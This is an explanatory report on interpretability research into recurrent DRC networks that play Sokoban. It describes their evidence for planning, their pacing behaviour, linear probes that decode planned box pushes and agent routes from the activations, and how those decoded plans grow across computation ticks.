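# Decoding planned box pushes and agent routes from the activations of Sokoban agents

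## What is the Sokoban agent, and why was it suspected of planning?

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target square. It is a common test of planning because a careless early push can ruin a level many moves later. In 2019, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a neural network called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) to play it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by numerical rewards. The network had no built-in planning procedure, yet it played better than networks that did, and it solved more levels when given extra time to compute. The researchers argued from this behaviour that it had learned to plan. Later researchers searched the memory of two networks of the same design for these plans.

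### The game and its levels

The player, or agent, moves one square up, down, left or right. If it moves into a box, it pushes the box one square in the same direction. If a wall or a second box is in the way, nothing moves. The agent cannot pull boxes.

Because the agent cannot pull boxes, mistakes can be permanent. To push a box left, the agent has to stand on its right. A box in a corner has walls on two sides, so the agent can never get behind it to push it out, and the level is lost unless the corner is a target. A box against a long straight wall can be pushed along the wall but not away from it. A subtler mistake is pushing a box onto the nearest target when it will block the only corridor to another one. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, and no known method for solving PSPACE-complete problems stays fast as the problems get larger.

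The levels come from Boxoban, a public collection that Guez, Mirza and colleagues generated by program for *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). Each level has four boxes and four targets on a 10x10 grid whose edge squares are all wall, which leaves an 8x8 playable area. The *unfiltered* set contains 900,000 training levels, just as the generator produced them. For the *medium* set, Guez and colleagues generated new levels and kept those that a small DRC network failed to solve in ten attempts. That network still solved about 95% of the unfiltered levels, even though they wiped its memory after every move. The *hard* set consists of 3,332 medium-type levels that a larger DRC failed to solve in ten attempts.

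The labels "medium" and "hard" describe difficulty for this kind of network, which may differ from difficulty for people. A network that reacts afresh to each board tends to fail on the medium levels, and most of the results on extra computing time come from those levels.

### Training without a model

Some game-playing systems, such as DeepMind's MuZero, contain an explicit model that predicts the result of a move and a search procedure that uses it to compare moves. Model-free agents such as the DRC have neither. The DRC takes in the current board and outputs a probability for each possible move (the policy) and a single number that estimates the reward still to come (the value).

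The agent receives +1 for pushing a box onto a target, -1 for pushing one off, and +10 for finishing the level. Each step also costs a little: 0.1 in the version that the research organisation FAR.AI trained, and 0.01 in the original. Leaving discounting aside, a level solved in 30 moves is therefore worth 4 + 10 - 3 = 11 at the higher cost and 13.7 at the lower one. Training aims at the discounted return

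$$G_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} \gamma^{\,t'-t} R_{t'}$$

where $R_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$ and $\gamma$ is 0.97, so that a reward loses 3% of its worth with every step of delay. After each batch of play, the training algorithm shifts the network's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$(g_t - v_\theta)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t)$$

Here $g_t$ is an estimate of the return from the play that followed, $v_\theta$ is the network's value estimate, and $\pi_\theta(a_t)$ is the probability it gave to the move it made. When $g_t$ is higher than $v_\theta$, training makes the move more likely in similar positions, and when it is lower, less likely. The reward does not depend on predicting the next board or writing down a sequence of moves, so if the network learned to do either, it did so because this helped it to score.

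### From the board to a move

In DRC(D,N), D is the number of memory layers and N is the number of times they all run per game step. Most of the research is on DRC(3,3), which turns a board into a move as follows.

First, an encoder with two convolutional layers processes the board. A convolutional layer computes each output square from a small window of input squares, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The encoder outputs 32 numbers, called channels, for each square.

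The encoding then enters three stacked ConvLSTM layers. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network in which learned gates control what the memory keeps, and a ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose connections are convolutions. Each layer carries two grids forward in time, the cell state $c$ and the hidden state $h$, both with 32 channels per square. On a 10x10 board, each grid has 3,200 numbers, for a total of 19,200 across the three layers.

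A tick is one pass through all three layers. The network performs three ticks on the same observation before each move, using the same weights each time, so it applies nine layers of computation before choosing an action. Each layer receives the encoding, the hidden state of the layer below and its own state from the previous tick. In place of a lower layer's hidden state, the bottom layer receives the top layer's hidden state from the previous tick.

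Within a layer, 3x3 convolutions over these inputs produce four grids, $f$, $i$, $j$ and $o$. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, give the update for the FAR.AI network, which in simplified notation is

$$c = f \odot c_{\text{prev}} + i \odot j, \qquad h = o \odot \tanh(c)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying number by number. The gates $f$ and $j$ pass through a sigmoid function and lie between 0 and 1. The other two, $i$ and $o$, pass through tanh and lie between -1 and 1, so they can be negative. Suppose that one channel on one square holds $c_{\text{prev}} = 0.5$, with $f = 0.9$, $i = -0.8$ and $j = 0.9$. The new cell state is 0.45 - 0.72 = -0.27. If $o$ is -0.5, the hidden state comes out at about +0.13: the layer has pushed its memory below zero and then flipped the sign on the way out.

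The difference from the 2019 design is partly notation. Guez and colleagues write $i$ for a sigmoid gate and multiply it by a separate tanh term, which gives the same kind of product as $i \odot j$. The substantive change is to $o$, which was a sigmoid in the original and so could not flip the sign of the value it multiplied. Signs matter because the FAR.AI network marks obstacles with negative values.

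Two additions support the layers. Pool-and-inject takes the mean and maximum of each hidden channel over the whole board, combines them linearly and feeds the result back to every square at the next tick. An extra input channel marks the edge of the board.

Finally, an output layer flattens the top layer's hidden state after the third tick into a list, passes it through 256 units and produces the move probabilities and the value. This is the only part with separate weights for each square, so it limits the complete network to one board size. It holds about 0.8 million of the FAR.AI network's 1.29 million parameters.

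Everything before the output layer preserves the layout of the board. A 3x3 kernel computes the new value at a square from that square and its eight neighbours, and padding at the edges keeps the grid from shrinking. The memory at row 3, column 5 is therefore most directly connected to the part of the board around row 3, column 5, at every layer and every tick. Researchers therefore know roughly where to look for information about a given square. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the FAR.AI network's channels are offset by a square or two from the board squares they describe, and they corrected for this before visualizing them.

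The kernels also limit how fast information travels. Through them, it moves one square per layer, so at most nine squares per game step. Pool-and-inject is faster, but it takes a mean or maximum over the whole board, which discards the locations of things.

### Two separately trained agents

Research on the internals of DRC(3,3) has mainly studied two trained networks. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained one in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, and this report calls it Bush et al.'s agent. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained the other, the FAR.AI agent, in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* and made it public. The 2025 paper on path channels also analyzes the FAR.AI agent.

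| | Bush et al.'s agent | The FAR.AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Symbolic: one of seven codes per square | RGB image, one pixel per square |
| Board | 8x8, no wall border | 10x10, with a wall border |
| Training steps | 250 million | 2.003 billion |
| Cost per step | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Actions | Four moves, or standing still | Four moves |
| Unfiltered test levels solved | 97.3% | 99.3% |
| Authors | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues (2024); Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) |

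Both agents trained on the unfiltered Boxoban levels, and the two teams share an author, Adrià Garriga-Alonso. But measurements of one agent don't necessarily apply to the other, because the FAR.AI agent trained eight times as long, receives a penalty ten times as large for every step, and cannot stay in place. A result found in both networks counts as a replication, but if only one team looked for it, it has been shown only for that team's network.

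### The behavioural evidence

Guez and colleagues took what they called a behaviourist approach, and did not claim to have seen a plan. They asked whether the agent had three properties one would expect of a planner: it should cope with new situations, learn from little data, and make good use of extra thinking time.

DRC(3,3) handled new situations very well. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of the unfiltered test levels, compared with 96% for a large ResNet, a deep network without memory. Three networks whose architectures imitate a planning procedure solved far fewer, at 84% (I2A), 57% (ATreeC) and 56% (VIN). I2A's developers had reported 90% under different training conditions, which would still put it third. DRC(3,3) trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by just 3.5% on levels with seven. The success rate of the smaller DRC(1,1) fell by 18.5%.

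In the test with little data, DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1) were each trained on only 10,000 levels. DRC(3,3) did 6.5% worse on unseen levels than on its training levels, while DRC(1,1) did 33.5% worse. A network that had only memorised solutions should do much worse on unseen levels, and one would naively expect DRC(3,3), the larger network, to memorise more.

Later researchers kept returning to the third test. Guez and colleagues held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of each level while the trained network kept computing over the unchanged board. With this extra time, the DRC networks solved about 5% more medium levels. A recurrent network with ordinary LSTM layers, which keep no map of the board, did not improve.

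Taufeeque's team repeated this with the FAR.AI agent. Six thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, and the benefit shrank slightly beyond sixteen steps. Bush and colleagues saw the same tendency in their own agent when they tested it with up to five thinking steps on 1,000 medium and 1,000 hard levels. The 2025 paper credits the 4.7% to the 2019 study and attributes it to ten repeats of the first observation, but this seems to combine two results. The 2019 study reports "about 5%" for up to ten steps, while the 2024 paper reports 4.7% for six.

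In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues examined the levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but failed without them. Without the thinking steps, the agent pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early on these levels. In one level, it first pushed a box one square to the right, then went back to deliver a second box, and by then a third could no longer reach its target. With thinking steps, it delivered the second box first and solved the level. Thinking steps helped more on levels with longer optimal solutions.

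Extra thinking steps did not always help. The agent solved one level with zero to sixteen thinking steps but failed it with thirty-two or more. The amount of thinking a level required also did not track the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine to solve it. If the network is searching, it does not seem to search the way A* does.

### Pacing

The FAR.AI agent also occasionally walks in a small circle, touching no box and ending where it started, even though each step reduces its reward by 0.1. Two billion steps of training should have removed this behavior unless it helped the agent in some way.

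Taufeeque's team proposed that walking in circles gives the agent time to plan. The agent has no action for standing still, so a circle is the nearest thing to a pause. A four-step circle lowers the total reward by 0.4 and delays every later reward, but a box stuck in the wrong place loses the agent the reward of 10 for finishing the level. The team collected 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, and most began within the first five steps, when a pause would be most useful.

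Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. A more exact test replaced a cycle of N steps with N thinking steps just as the agent was about to walk it. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps, which is the median length of a whole solution on the unfiltered training levels. In those levels, then, standing still could replace walking the cycle.

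In a third experiment, the team trained new networks with an explicit action for doing nothing and varied its penalty from 0.05 to 0.1, while keeping the penalty for a move at 0.1. Networks with a smaller penalty for doing nothing did so more often, but the total number of steps spent in cycles or standing still stayed roughly the same. This fits the idea that the networks pause deliberately. The evidence is less clear than that from the substitution test, because the share of levels solved varied between 60% and 70% across these networks. The team describes this as similar performance, but it is a fairly large difference. Some cycles are probably accidents, as the team acknowledges.

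### Why this does not settle the matter

The pacing results are good evidence that the network needs time before it commits to a push, but they reveal little about what it does with that time. Bush and colleagues note that the behaviour could instead come from complicated learned heuristics that look like planning on these puzzles.

A network could benefit from waiting without planning. Information about walls and targets spreads through the memory a few squares at a time, and on a winding board it may need several game steps to reach the square where it matters. A network could spread only information about which pushes would get a box stuck, then make whichever move looked safest. Waiting would help it make fewer greedy pushes at the start, so training might well teach it to pace. It would never hold a route for a box from its current square to a target. Good results with seven boxes do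 not rule out this heuristic, since such local rules carry over to new layouts quite well.

To tell the two apart, researchers have to look at the activations, the numbers inside the network while it plays. Their main tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that they train afterwards, with the network frozen. The probe takes a list of activations $g$, computes a score $l_k = w_k^\top g$ for each possible label $k$, and predicts the label with the highest score. For example, to predict which way a box will leave a square, a probe can take the 32 cell-state numbers at that square and choose among UP, DOWN, LEFT, RIGHT and NEVER. This probe has 160 weights, too few to solve the puzzle by itself. If it predicts well, the information was most likely already in the activations in a simple form. To find out whether the network uses that information, researchers have to change the activations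 and watch what the agent does.

Accuracy is a poor measure of such a probe, because most squares never see a box. Take 100 squares of which 90 have the label NEVER and 10 have LEFT. A useless probe that always predicts NEVER is right 90% of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore use the macro F1 score. For each label,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the squares correctly given that label, $FP$ those wrongly given it and $FN$ those that should have had it and did not. The macro F1 is the plain average over the labels. The useless probe scores 180/190, or 0.95, on NEVER and 0 on LEFT, for a macro F1 of 0.47. A better probe that finds 8 of the 10 LEFT squares and raises 4 false alarms scores 0.97 and 0.73, for a macro F1 of 0.85. Its accuracy is 94%, which hardly looks like an improvement on 90%.

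Taufeeque's team calculate F1 differently from Bush's team in the 2024 paper, pooling the yes-or-no judgements for all labels into a single count, so the two teams' scores are not directly comparable. Within the 2024 paper, the scores give a first link between pacing and the network's internal activity. The team trained a probe for box directions and compared its scores on steps in cycles with its scores on other steps taken equally far into a level. At the start of a cycle, the probe's predictions matched the agent's later pushes with an F1 of 51%, compared with 68% at the other steps. The score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and by 0.60 outside them. The agent therefore tends to start pacing when the pushes decoded from its memory still predict its later pushes relatively poorly, and the predictions improve faster while it paces.

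## How are future box pushes and agent moves read from its activations?

A probe can detect only what it is trained to predict, so Bush and colleagues first had to decide what a plan might consist of. Only the agent and the boxes move in Sokoban, and what can happen on a square depends mostly on the squares next to it. The researchers guessed from this that the network would store its plan square by square rather than as a single list of moves. They defined two labels for every square of the board and trained probes to predict both.

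### The two labels

*Box Push Direction* is the direction in which the next box to leave a square will go. *Agent Approach Direction* is the direction of the agent's next step onto a square. Each label is UP, DOWN, LEFT, RIGHT or NEVER, where NEVER means that no such push or step happens in the rest of the episode. In symbols, the Box Push Direction of square $s$ at step $t$ is

$$C_B(s,t) = \begin{cases} d_{\tau} & \text{where } \tau \ge t \text{ is the first step at which a box leaves } s \\ \text{NEVER} & \text{if there is no such step} \end{cases}$$

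where $d_\tau$ is the direction of the agent's move at step $\tau$. Agent Approach Direction, $C_A$, has the same form, except that $\tau$ is the first step at which the agent moves onto $s$.

These labels depend on what the agent does later, so researchers cannot work them out from the board alone. They have to let the agent finish the episode and then label every earlier step from the record. One way is to set every square to NEVER and go through the record backwards, with each earlier move overwriting the label of the square it concerns. The labels follow the agent's actual behaviour, including its mistakes. If the agent pushes a box into a corner and loses the level, the correct label for the square the box left is the direction of that push.

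Suppose a box stands on square A, with B to its right and C to the right of B. The last free target, D, is directly below C. The agent stands to the left of A. It pushes the box right twice, which brings the agent to B and the box to C. It then walks up to E, the square above B, and right to F, the square above C. Finally, it pushes the box down onto D and finishes the level.

| Square | Box label before the first push | Box label after it | Agent label before the first push | Agent label after it |
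|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | RIGHT | NEVER | RIGHT | NEVER |
| B | RIGHT | RIGHT | RIGHT | RIGHT |
| C | DOWN | DOWN | DOWN | DOWN |
| D | NEVER | NEVER | NEVER | NEVER |
| E | NEVER | NEVER | UP | UP |
| F | NEVER | NEVER | RIGHT | RIGHT |

The first push changes only the labels of A, since no other box will leave A and the agent will not return to it. The two labels match on A, B and C because the agent moves a box off a square by stepping onto that square. The agent walks without pushing on E and F, so only the agent label has a direction there.

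Each label records only the next crossing of a square. Suppose the agent crosses a corridor square going left at step 4 and right at step 11. The square's agent label is LEFT up to step 4, then RIGHT until the agent has crossed again at step 11, then NEVER. Before step 4, the label doesn't show the second crossing. Likewise, if two boxes cross one square in different directions, the box label shows only the direction of the next push. The labels also don't contain times, so even a perfect set wouldn't show which of four boxes the agent will push first.

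Bush and colleagues' definition of the agent label is easy to misread. They write that the directions are those of the agent's movement, but their example gives the label LEFT to a square that the agent enters "from the left", which would mean the agent is moving right. The caption to their illustration of the labels only equates each arrow with its label, so it doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Elsewhere, though, they describe the arrows as steps onto a square in the direction shown, and contrast the label with the direction in which the agent leaves. Movement direction is therefore the better reading, and the table above uses it. The choice affects how to read a map of arrows but not the classifier's scores, which would be the same if the names LEFT and RIGHT were swapped throughout.

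### The probes and what they compete against

Bush and colleagues trained separate probes on each of the network's three layers, using the cell state after the third and last tick of each game step. Their smallest probe, called 1x1, is the 160-weight probe from the previous section. It takes only the numbers at the square it classifies. A 3x3 probe also takes the numbers at the eight surrounding squares, so it has 9 × 32 × 5 = 1,440 weights. Each probe applies the same weights at every square, so it cannot learn that boxes tend to go left in a particular part of the board.

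The training data came from 3,000 episodes on unfiltered training levels, about 106,600 game steps. Each step provides 64 labelled squares, which gives about 6.8 million examples in total. The probes have at most 1,440 weights, so they are unlikely to have memorized the examples. The team tested the probes on 1,000 further episodes from the unfiltered validation levels, and repeated the training from five random starting points. For the 1x1 probes on the cell state, the standard deviation of each label's F1 score across these runs was below 0.001.

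A probe might also do well because the answer is obvious from the board. To check this, the team trained baseline probes of the same kind on the observation, which gives each square one of seven codes. The table shows macro F1, calculated by averaging the per-label F1 scores in the paper's appendix.

| Input to the probe | Agent label, 1x1 | Agent label, 3x3 | Box label, 1x1 | Box label, 3x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
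| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Observation only | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

*Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, Bush's blog post summarizing the work, gives the same result in rounder numbers, with scores above 0.8 for the agent and 0.86 for boxes, against baselines of 0.2 and 0.25.

Even these baselines get most of their score from NEVER. Over the four directions alone, the 1x1 baseline for boxes averages an F1 of 0.08, while the layer 2 probe averages 0.92. The baseline scores zero on UP, DOWN and LEFT. With only seven possible inputs, it can give at most seven different answers, and it seems to predict RIGHT for squares that hold a box and NEVER for the rest. Its precision on RIGHT is 27.07% for both the agent label and the box label. This fits the explanation, because the agent can only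 step onto a square that holds a box by pushing the box, so the two labels are always the same there.

So the network's memory contains much information about future pushes and steps that a linear probe cannot get from the nearby squares of the board. That baseline is fairly weak, because it receives at most nine squares, while each number in the memory may depend on the whole board after several game steps of computation. In a narrow corridor, a program that had computed the locations of the walls and targets could often identify the only useful direction without planning. To test whether the network uses the information, the researchers later edited the memory with the probes' weight vectors.

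### How local the information is

Bush and colleagues also compared the two probe sizes to test whether the information about a square sits at the matching position in the memory or is spread over neighbouring positions. The 3x3 probes scored between 0.01 and 0.08 higher than the 1x1 probes on the cell state, and 0.24 and 0.27 higher on the baseline. The baseline gains so much because a probe that receives the neighbouring squares can rule out pushes into walls. The team concluded from the much smaller gains on the cell state that the network stores each label at the square it describes.

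The conclusion is mostly right, but this comparison makes it look stronger than it is, because a probe that already scores 0.87 cannot gain 0.27. The extra squares matter quite a lot in some cases. For box labels in layer 3, the 3x3 probe closes about half of the gap between the 1x1 probe's score and a perfect one. The 1x1 probe's own score is better evidence for localization. In layer 2, it reaches a macro F1 of 0.93 on box labels using 32 numbers from a single square, and including the neighbouring squares barely improves the score.

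The gains in the other layers have at least two possible explanations besides the labels themselves being spread out. First, routes are continuous, so the neighbours' labels are good clues. For example, if the square to the left has the box label RIGHT, a box is probably about to arrive. Second, the activations may be slightly misaligned with the squares they describe. In the FAR.AI network, some channels are offset by a square or two, and a 3x3 probe could correct for a shift of one square where a 1x1 probe could not. In Bush's agent, the 1x1 scores for box labels in layer 3 range from 0.81 for LEFT to 0.88 for UP, while the 3x3 scores all lie between 0.92 and 0.93. A shift that differs between directions could produce this pattern, but so could other causes.

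Bush and colleagues also tried 5x5 and 7x7 probes. Again, the extra squares improved scores much less on the cell state than on the observation. They used 1x1 probes for most of their later experiments. Probes can decode the labels from all three layers, and Bush and colleagues suggest that the network refines one plan from layer to layer instead of using each layer for a different function.

### Other ways a plan might be stored

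The two labels were a guess, and the scores would mean less if any label about the future worked equally well, so Bush and colleagues tested several alternatives.

One test used labels without directions, which recorded only whether the agent would later step onto a square or whether a box would later leave it. These labels could be decoded from a network that merely marked squares as "in use", without representing which way anything would move. If Bush's agent worked like that, the probes should have done far better on these simpler labels than on the directional ones, but they did only slightly better. The team suggests that the remaining difference comes from squares that the agent will visit by a route it has not yet settled on.

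Another alternative pair of labels swapped arriving and leaving. *Agent Exit Direction* is the direction the agent next leaves a square, and *Box Approach Direction* is the direction the next box arrives. In the example above, the agent enters B going right and leaves it going up, so B has the approach label RIGHT and the exit label UP. With 1x1 probes, the agent's approach label was moderately easier to decode than its exit label. For boxes, the original label, which gives the direction the box leaves, was slightly easier to decode than the approach label. This fits the rules of the game, since the agent pushes a box off a square by moving onto that square.

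The hypothesis that differed most from the others was that the network stores a timed list of moves, such as left, left, up, right. The team tested this by training probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. A timed list isn't tied to particular squares of the board, so each probe received a layer's entire cell state and needed 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as a 1x1 probe. The probes performed only slightly better than a baseline trained on the whole observation.

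Bush and colleagues consider the timed-list hypothesis falsified, but they have ruled out only a list that a linear probe could read. A network could encode one in a more complicated way. Still, the poor scores are what we would expect if the plan is a map. To get the next move from a map, one has to find the agent and then check the arrows on the squares around it. A linear probe adds up fixed contributions from all positions, so it cannot select different squares depending on where the agent stands. The map also doesn't specify which of several routes the agent will follow first.

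The agent's next move is easier to find, at least in the FAR.AI network. Taufeeque and colleagues decoded it from single squares of that network's top layer with F1 scores between 85% and 92%, depending on the direction. This is not surprising, since the top layer feeds the output that picks the move.

### The probes for the FAR.AI agent

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) used the square-by-square design from Bush's team but changed nearly every detail. Their probes take the hidden and cell states of all three layers at one square, 192 numbers in all. They trained the probes on the hard levels, where a greedy approach tends to fail, and left out the first five steps of every episode because the plan might still be forming. Bush and colleagues describe no such exclusion. The scores above come from ordinary Boxoban levels, although Taufeeque and colleagues write that Bush's team evaluated its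 probes on simple toy levels. That description is true of the experiments in which Bush's team edited the agent's memory.

The FAR.AI probes are also trained with an L1 penalty, a term in the training loss proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty reduces weights that contribute little to exactly zero, which leaves a *sparse* probe that depends on only a few of its inputs. The team tried several penalty strengths and chose one by comparing F1 scores on held-out data.

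Taufeeque's team use the same direction labels as Bush's team for boxes but define the agent's label differently, although they describe both as the same. They define the agent's label as the direction it takes *from* a square, which matches Agent Exit Direction. For square B in the example, a perfect probe from Taufeeque's team would therefore output UP, while a perfect probe from Bush's team would output RIGHT.

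The team also trained probes for which box the agent will push next, which target it will fill next, and whether it is pacing.

| What the probe predicts | Best F1 | F1 of the sparse probe | Non-zero weights in the sparse probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box directions | 86.4% | 73.1% | 63 |
| Agent directions | 72.3% | 61.3% | 121 |
| Next box | 74.2% | 69.7% | 51 |
| Next target | 54.3% | 44.0% | 32 |
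| Pacing | 31.0% | 31.0% | 5 |

The pooled F1 in this table presumably covers only the four directions, in which case 86.4% is a strong result. If the pool also included NEVER, the score would equal plain accuracy, because every wrong answer would count once as a false positive for the label the probe chose and once as a false negative for the label it missed. A probe that always answered NEVER would then probably beat 72.3%, since 36 of the 100 squares on this board are border wall that the agent can never enter.

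Box directions are easier to decode than agent directions both in Bush's agent and in a second network with different training and inputs and harder levels. The size of the gap is harder to interpret because part of it may come from the exit label, which was also the harder label to decode in Bush's tests.

The next box is fairly easy to decode, but the next target is much harder. The network therefore holds some information about the order of the boxes, which the direction labels leave out, but knowing the next box does not determine the order of the other three.

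The sparse probes suggest that much of the information is in a few channels. A box-direction probe with inputs from all three layers has 960 weights, but it reached an F1 of 73.1% with just 63 of them non-zero. In later work on the same network, Taufeeque and colleagues did not use probes and found individual channels that directly mark future moves.

The 2024 paper also reports that the box-direction probe predicts pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The many NEVER squares may inflate that accuracy. Still, 50 steps is longer than many complete solutions, and the probe could not decode pushes that far ahead from a network that computed only its next few moves.

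### From single squares to routes

Researchers draw a decoded plan by applying the probe to every square and putting an arrow wherever it predicts a direction. A box's route starts at the box and follows the arrow on each square to the next. In the example, the route runs from A to B to C to D, the target, where the label NEVER ends it. The agent labels give a second map in the same way, and Bush and colleagues treat the two maps together as the agent's plan.

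The 1x1 probe classifies each square separately, without access to its predictions for neighbouring squares, and its training does not reward connected paths. Yet the predicted arrows usually form continuous paths from boxes to targets, and in many of the published examples they form a full solution of the level early in the episode. The probe cannot have added that continuity, so it must come from the network's memory. This is better evidence for a plan than a high F1 score, which could in principle result from many unconnected guesses.

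A high score also does not guarantee a usable route. In layer 2, the probe finds about 92% of the squares with a box direction. If its misses were independent, it would find every square of a twelve-square route only about 37% of the time. Errors probably cluster, which would leave more routes intact, but gaps are common enough that one of the example plans in Bush's main text is missing an arrow it needs.

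Bush and colleagues examined mistakes in the maps from all three layers across 18 levels. They chose moments when at least one layer held a complete solution, so the examples illustrate the kinds of mistakes that occur in those cases, but not how often the plans are wrong. The box maps contained far fewer mistakes than the agent maps. The agent maps usually had the right overall path but a few wrong arrows, which tended to be where the agent was walking between pushes.

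Bush's team infer that the network mainly plans routes for the boxes and then fills in the agent's movements where it needs them. This is plausible, but a network that planned boxes and agent together could show the same pattern of errors, because the agent's path is also harder to predict for simpler reasons. On open floor, going up and then right is as long as going right and then up, so the puzzle doesn't favor either route. The agent also recrosses squares more often than boxes do, and the agent label for a square changes with every crossing.

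The mistakes almost always disappeared later in the episode, so Bush and colleagues see most of them as intermediate stages of planning, such as a route that the network evaluates before settling on another. Some wrong arrows appeared only briefly and in only one layer, within an otherwise correct plan, and the team suggests that the network may be testing variations. Similarly, in one level, the probe for the FAR.AI agent first marked a route down and to the right for the fourth box, a plausible alternative that the agent did not take.

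Some of this correction would happen anyway, because the labels record what the agent eventually does and there is less left to predict as the episode goes on. An arrow can also be wrong even though the memory holds the right direction, if the direction is stored in a form that the probe's 160 weights cannot decode. Separating these possibilities requires holding the board still, so that the task stays the same, and checking whether the arrows improve from one tick to the next.

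## How does the decoded plan grow during computation?

The board does not change during thinking steps, so five of them give 15 ticks of computation on the same board. The correct labels also stay the same, because the agent has not yet made any of the pushes or moves they record.

### Decoding at every tick

Bush and colleagues applied their probes, which they had trained only on third-tick activations, after every tick. If $g_n(s)$ stands for the 32 cell-state numbers at square $s$ after tick $n$, the decoded label is

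$$\hat{C}_n(s) = \arg\max_k \; w_k^\top g_n(s)$$

The weight vectors $w_k$ are the same at every tick $n$, so any arrow that appears, turns or disappears between two ticks reflects a change in the network's memory.

The method assumes that the memory stores directions in the same form at every tick. This is plausible because the layers use the same weights at every tick, and each tick starts from the previous tick's final state. However, the output layer uses only the third tick, so the first two could hold unfinished results in a form that the probe decodes badly. A low score at tick 1 or 2 may therefore understate what the network has computed. Comparing ticks 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 avoids this problem because the probe then gets the kind of input it was trained on.

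### How much the plan improves

Bush's team forced five thinking steps at the start of 1,000 episodes and compared the decoded plan at each of the 15 ticks with what the agent later did. The macro F1 rose with the number of ticks for both the box and agent labels in all three layers.

In the blog post *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, Bush argues that there would be no particular reason for a network that only looked up remembered move sequences to become more accurate while the agent waits. This is a fair argument against lookup, but it is weaker against a heuristic that spreads information over the board, because that would also take several ticks to settle.

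The score also measures how well the decoded plan matches the agent's later behaviour, which is not quite the same as how good the plan is. If the stored plan drifted at random during the pause and the agent followed the plan it held at the end, F1 would still rise, because the last plan would match the agent's behaviour best even if the plan never improved. This probably isn't what happens, since thinking steps also help the agent solve more levels, but the F1 curve alone doesn't rule it out.

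In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tracked the FAR.AI agent's box plans with two measures that don't use the agent's later behaviour. For the first, they followed the arrows from each box to the end of the chain and added up the lengths of these chains. For the second, they counted every square with an arrow, whether or not it was linked to a box. Both measures increased with thinking steps, as did the probe's F1.

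The same growth can change the two measures by quite different amounts. In the earlier example, a box goes from A through B and C to the target D. If only B and C have arrows, the count is 2 but the chain length is 0, because the box's own square has no arrow to follow. When an arrow appears on A, the count rises to 3 and the chain length rises from 0 to 3. The chain length therefore doesn't reflect a route growing back from a target until that route reaches a box. Neither measure reflects how good the route is, and a detour scores higher than a direct path.

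The FAR.AI probe's training data may exaggerate the early part of the improvement in F1 because it left out the first five steps of each episode. The probe therefore had few examples of half-formed plans, which may look different in the memory from finished ones. Bush's team found the same upward trend with probes trained on whole episodes, so the missing steps are unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

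### Growth from targets and from boxes

The averages do not show the order in which squares join a route. Two networks could build the same final map from opposite ends of the route. If we assume for simplicity that each growing end gains one square per tick, the arrows for the route from A to D would appear as follows.

| Tick | Growth from the box | Growth from the target | Growth from both ends |
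|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | A, C |
| 2 | A, B | B, C | A, B, C |
| 3 | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |

Only the maps from the first two ticks distinguish the three cases. Growth from both ends also takes fewer ticks than growth from one end, about half as many on a long route.

Bush's team looked for these patterns in handcrafted levels designed to make the routes easy to see. They published five examples of each pattern and drew only the box arrows, because an agent's path often crosses itself, which makes it hard to tell why a square has gained an arrow. In each set of five, two examples show six consecutive ticks. The other three show one map per game step for six steps, so consecutive maps are three ticks apart and the agent may have moved between them.

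In one of the tick-by-tick examples, decoded from layer 3, a route grows backward from the lower-right target. Arrows are added between the first and fifth ticks until the route reaches the lower-right box. The network therefore represents the box's final push before its first. The agent makes its first move after the third tick, so it has already moved once when the route is complete.

In a forward example, decoded from layer 1, a route starts at the bottom-right box and gains squares in the direction of travel. It then joins a second piece, which grew backward from the top-right target, and the two form a single route. This example has one map per game step, so it shows growth from both ends of a route but not how much each tick adds. (The overview figure at the start of the paper also has one example of each kind. Its caption describes panel C as backward and panel D as forward, while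 the main text swaps the letters. The descriptions here follow the captions.)

In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues also saw the plan grow from both ends in the FAR.AI agent. They added up two of the channels that mark box moves instead of using a probe. In a level with two equally good routes from a box to a target, parts of both routes were visible by the second tick of the episode. The routes kept growing until the second tick of the third game step, six ticks later. This result again comes from a single chosen level, but the network was trained separately and the method was different.

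Maps like these could also arise without anything passing from one square to the next. An arrow appears when the probe's score for a direction exceeds its score for NEVER. If the scores along a whole route rose together but started higher near the box, the arrows would still appear in order from the box outward. The maps cannot rule this out. The FAR.AI agent's weights provide more direct evidence that the plan spreads between squares, because they contain kernels that lengthen a route by a few moves per tick.

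### Several routes in one tick

The network can also lengthen more than one route at a time. In the plan decoded from layer 2 in one level, the routes to the two topmost targets both grow at the third tick. In the plan decoded from layer 3 in another level, two parts grow at the same time after the third tick.

Bush and colleagues' three other examples are less convincing. They describe two as showing growth at a particular tick and the third as showing growth over the second tick, but according to the caption for the whole set, the maps come from the last tick of successive game steps. If the caption is right, consecutive maps are three ticks apart, and the routes could have grown one after the other.

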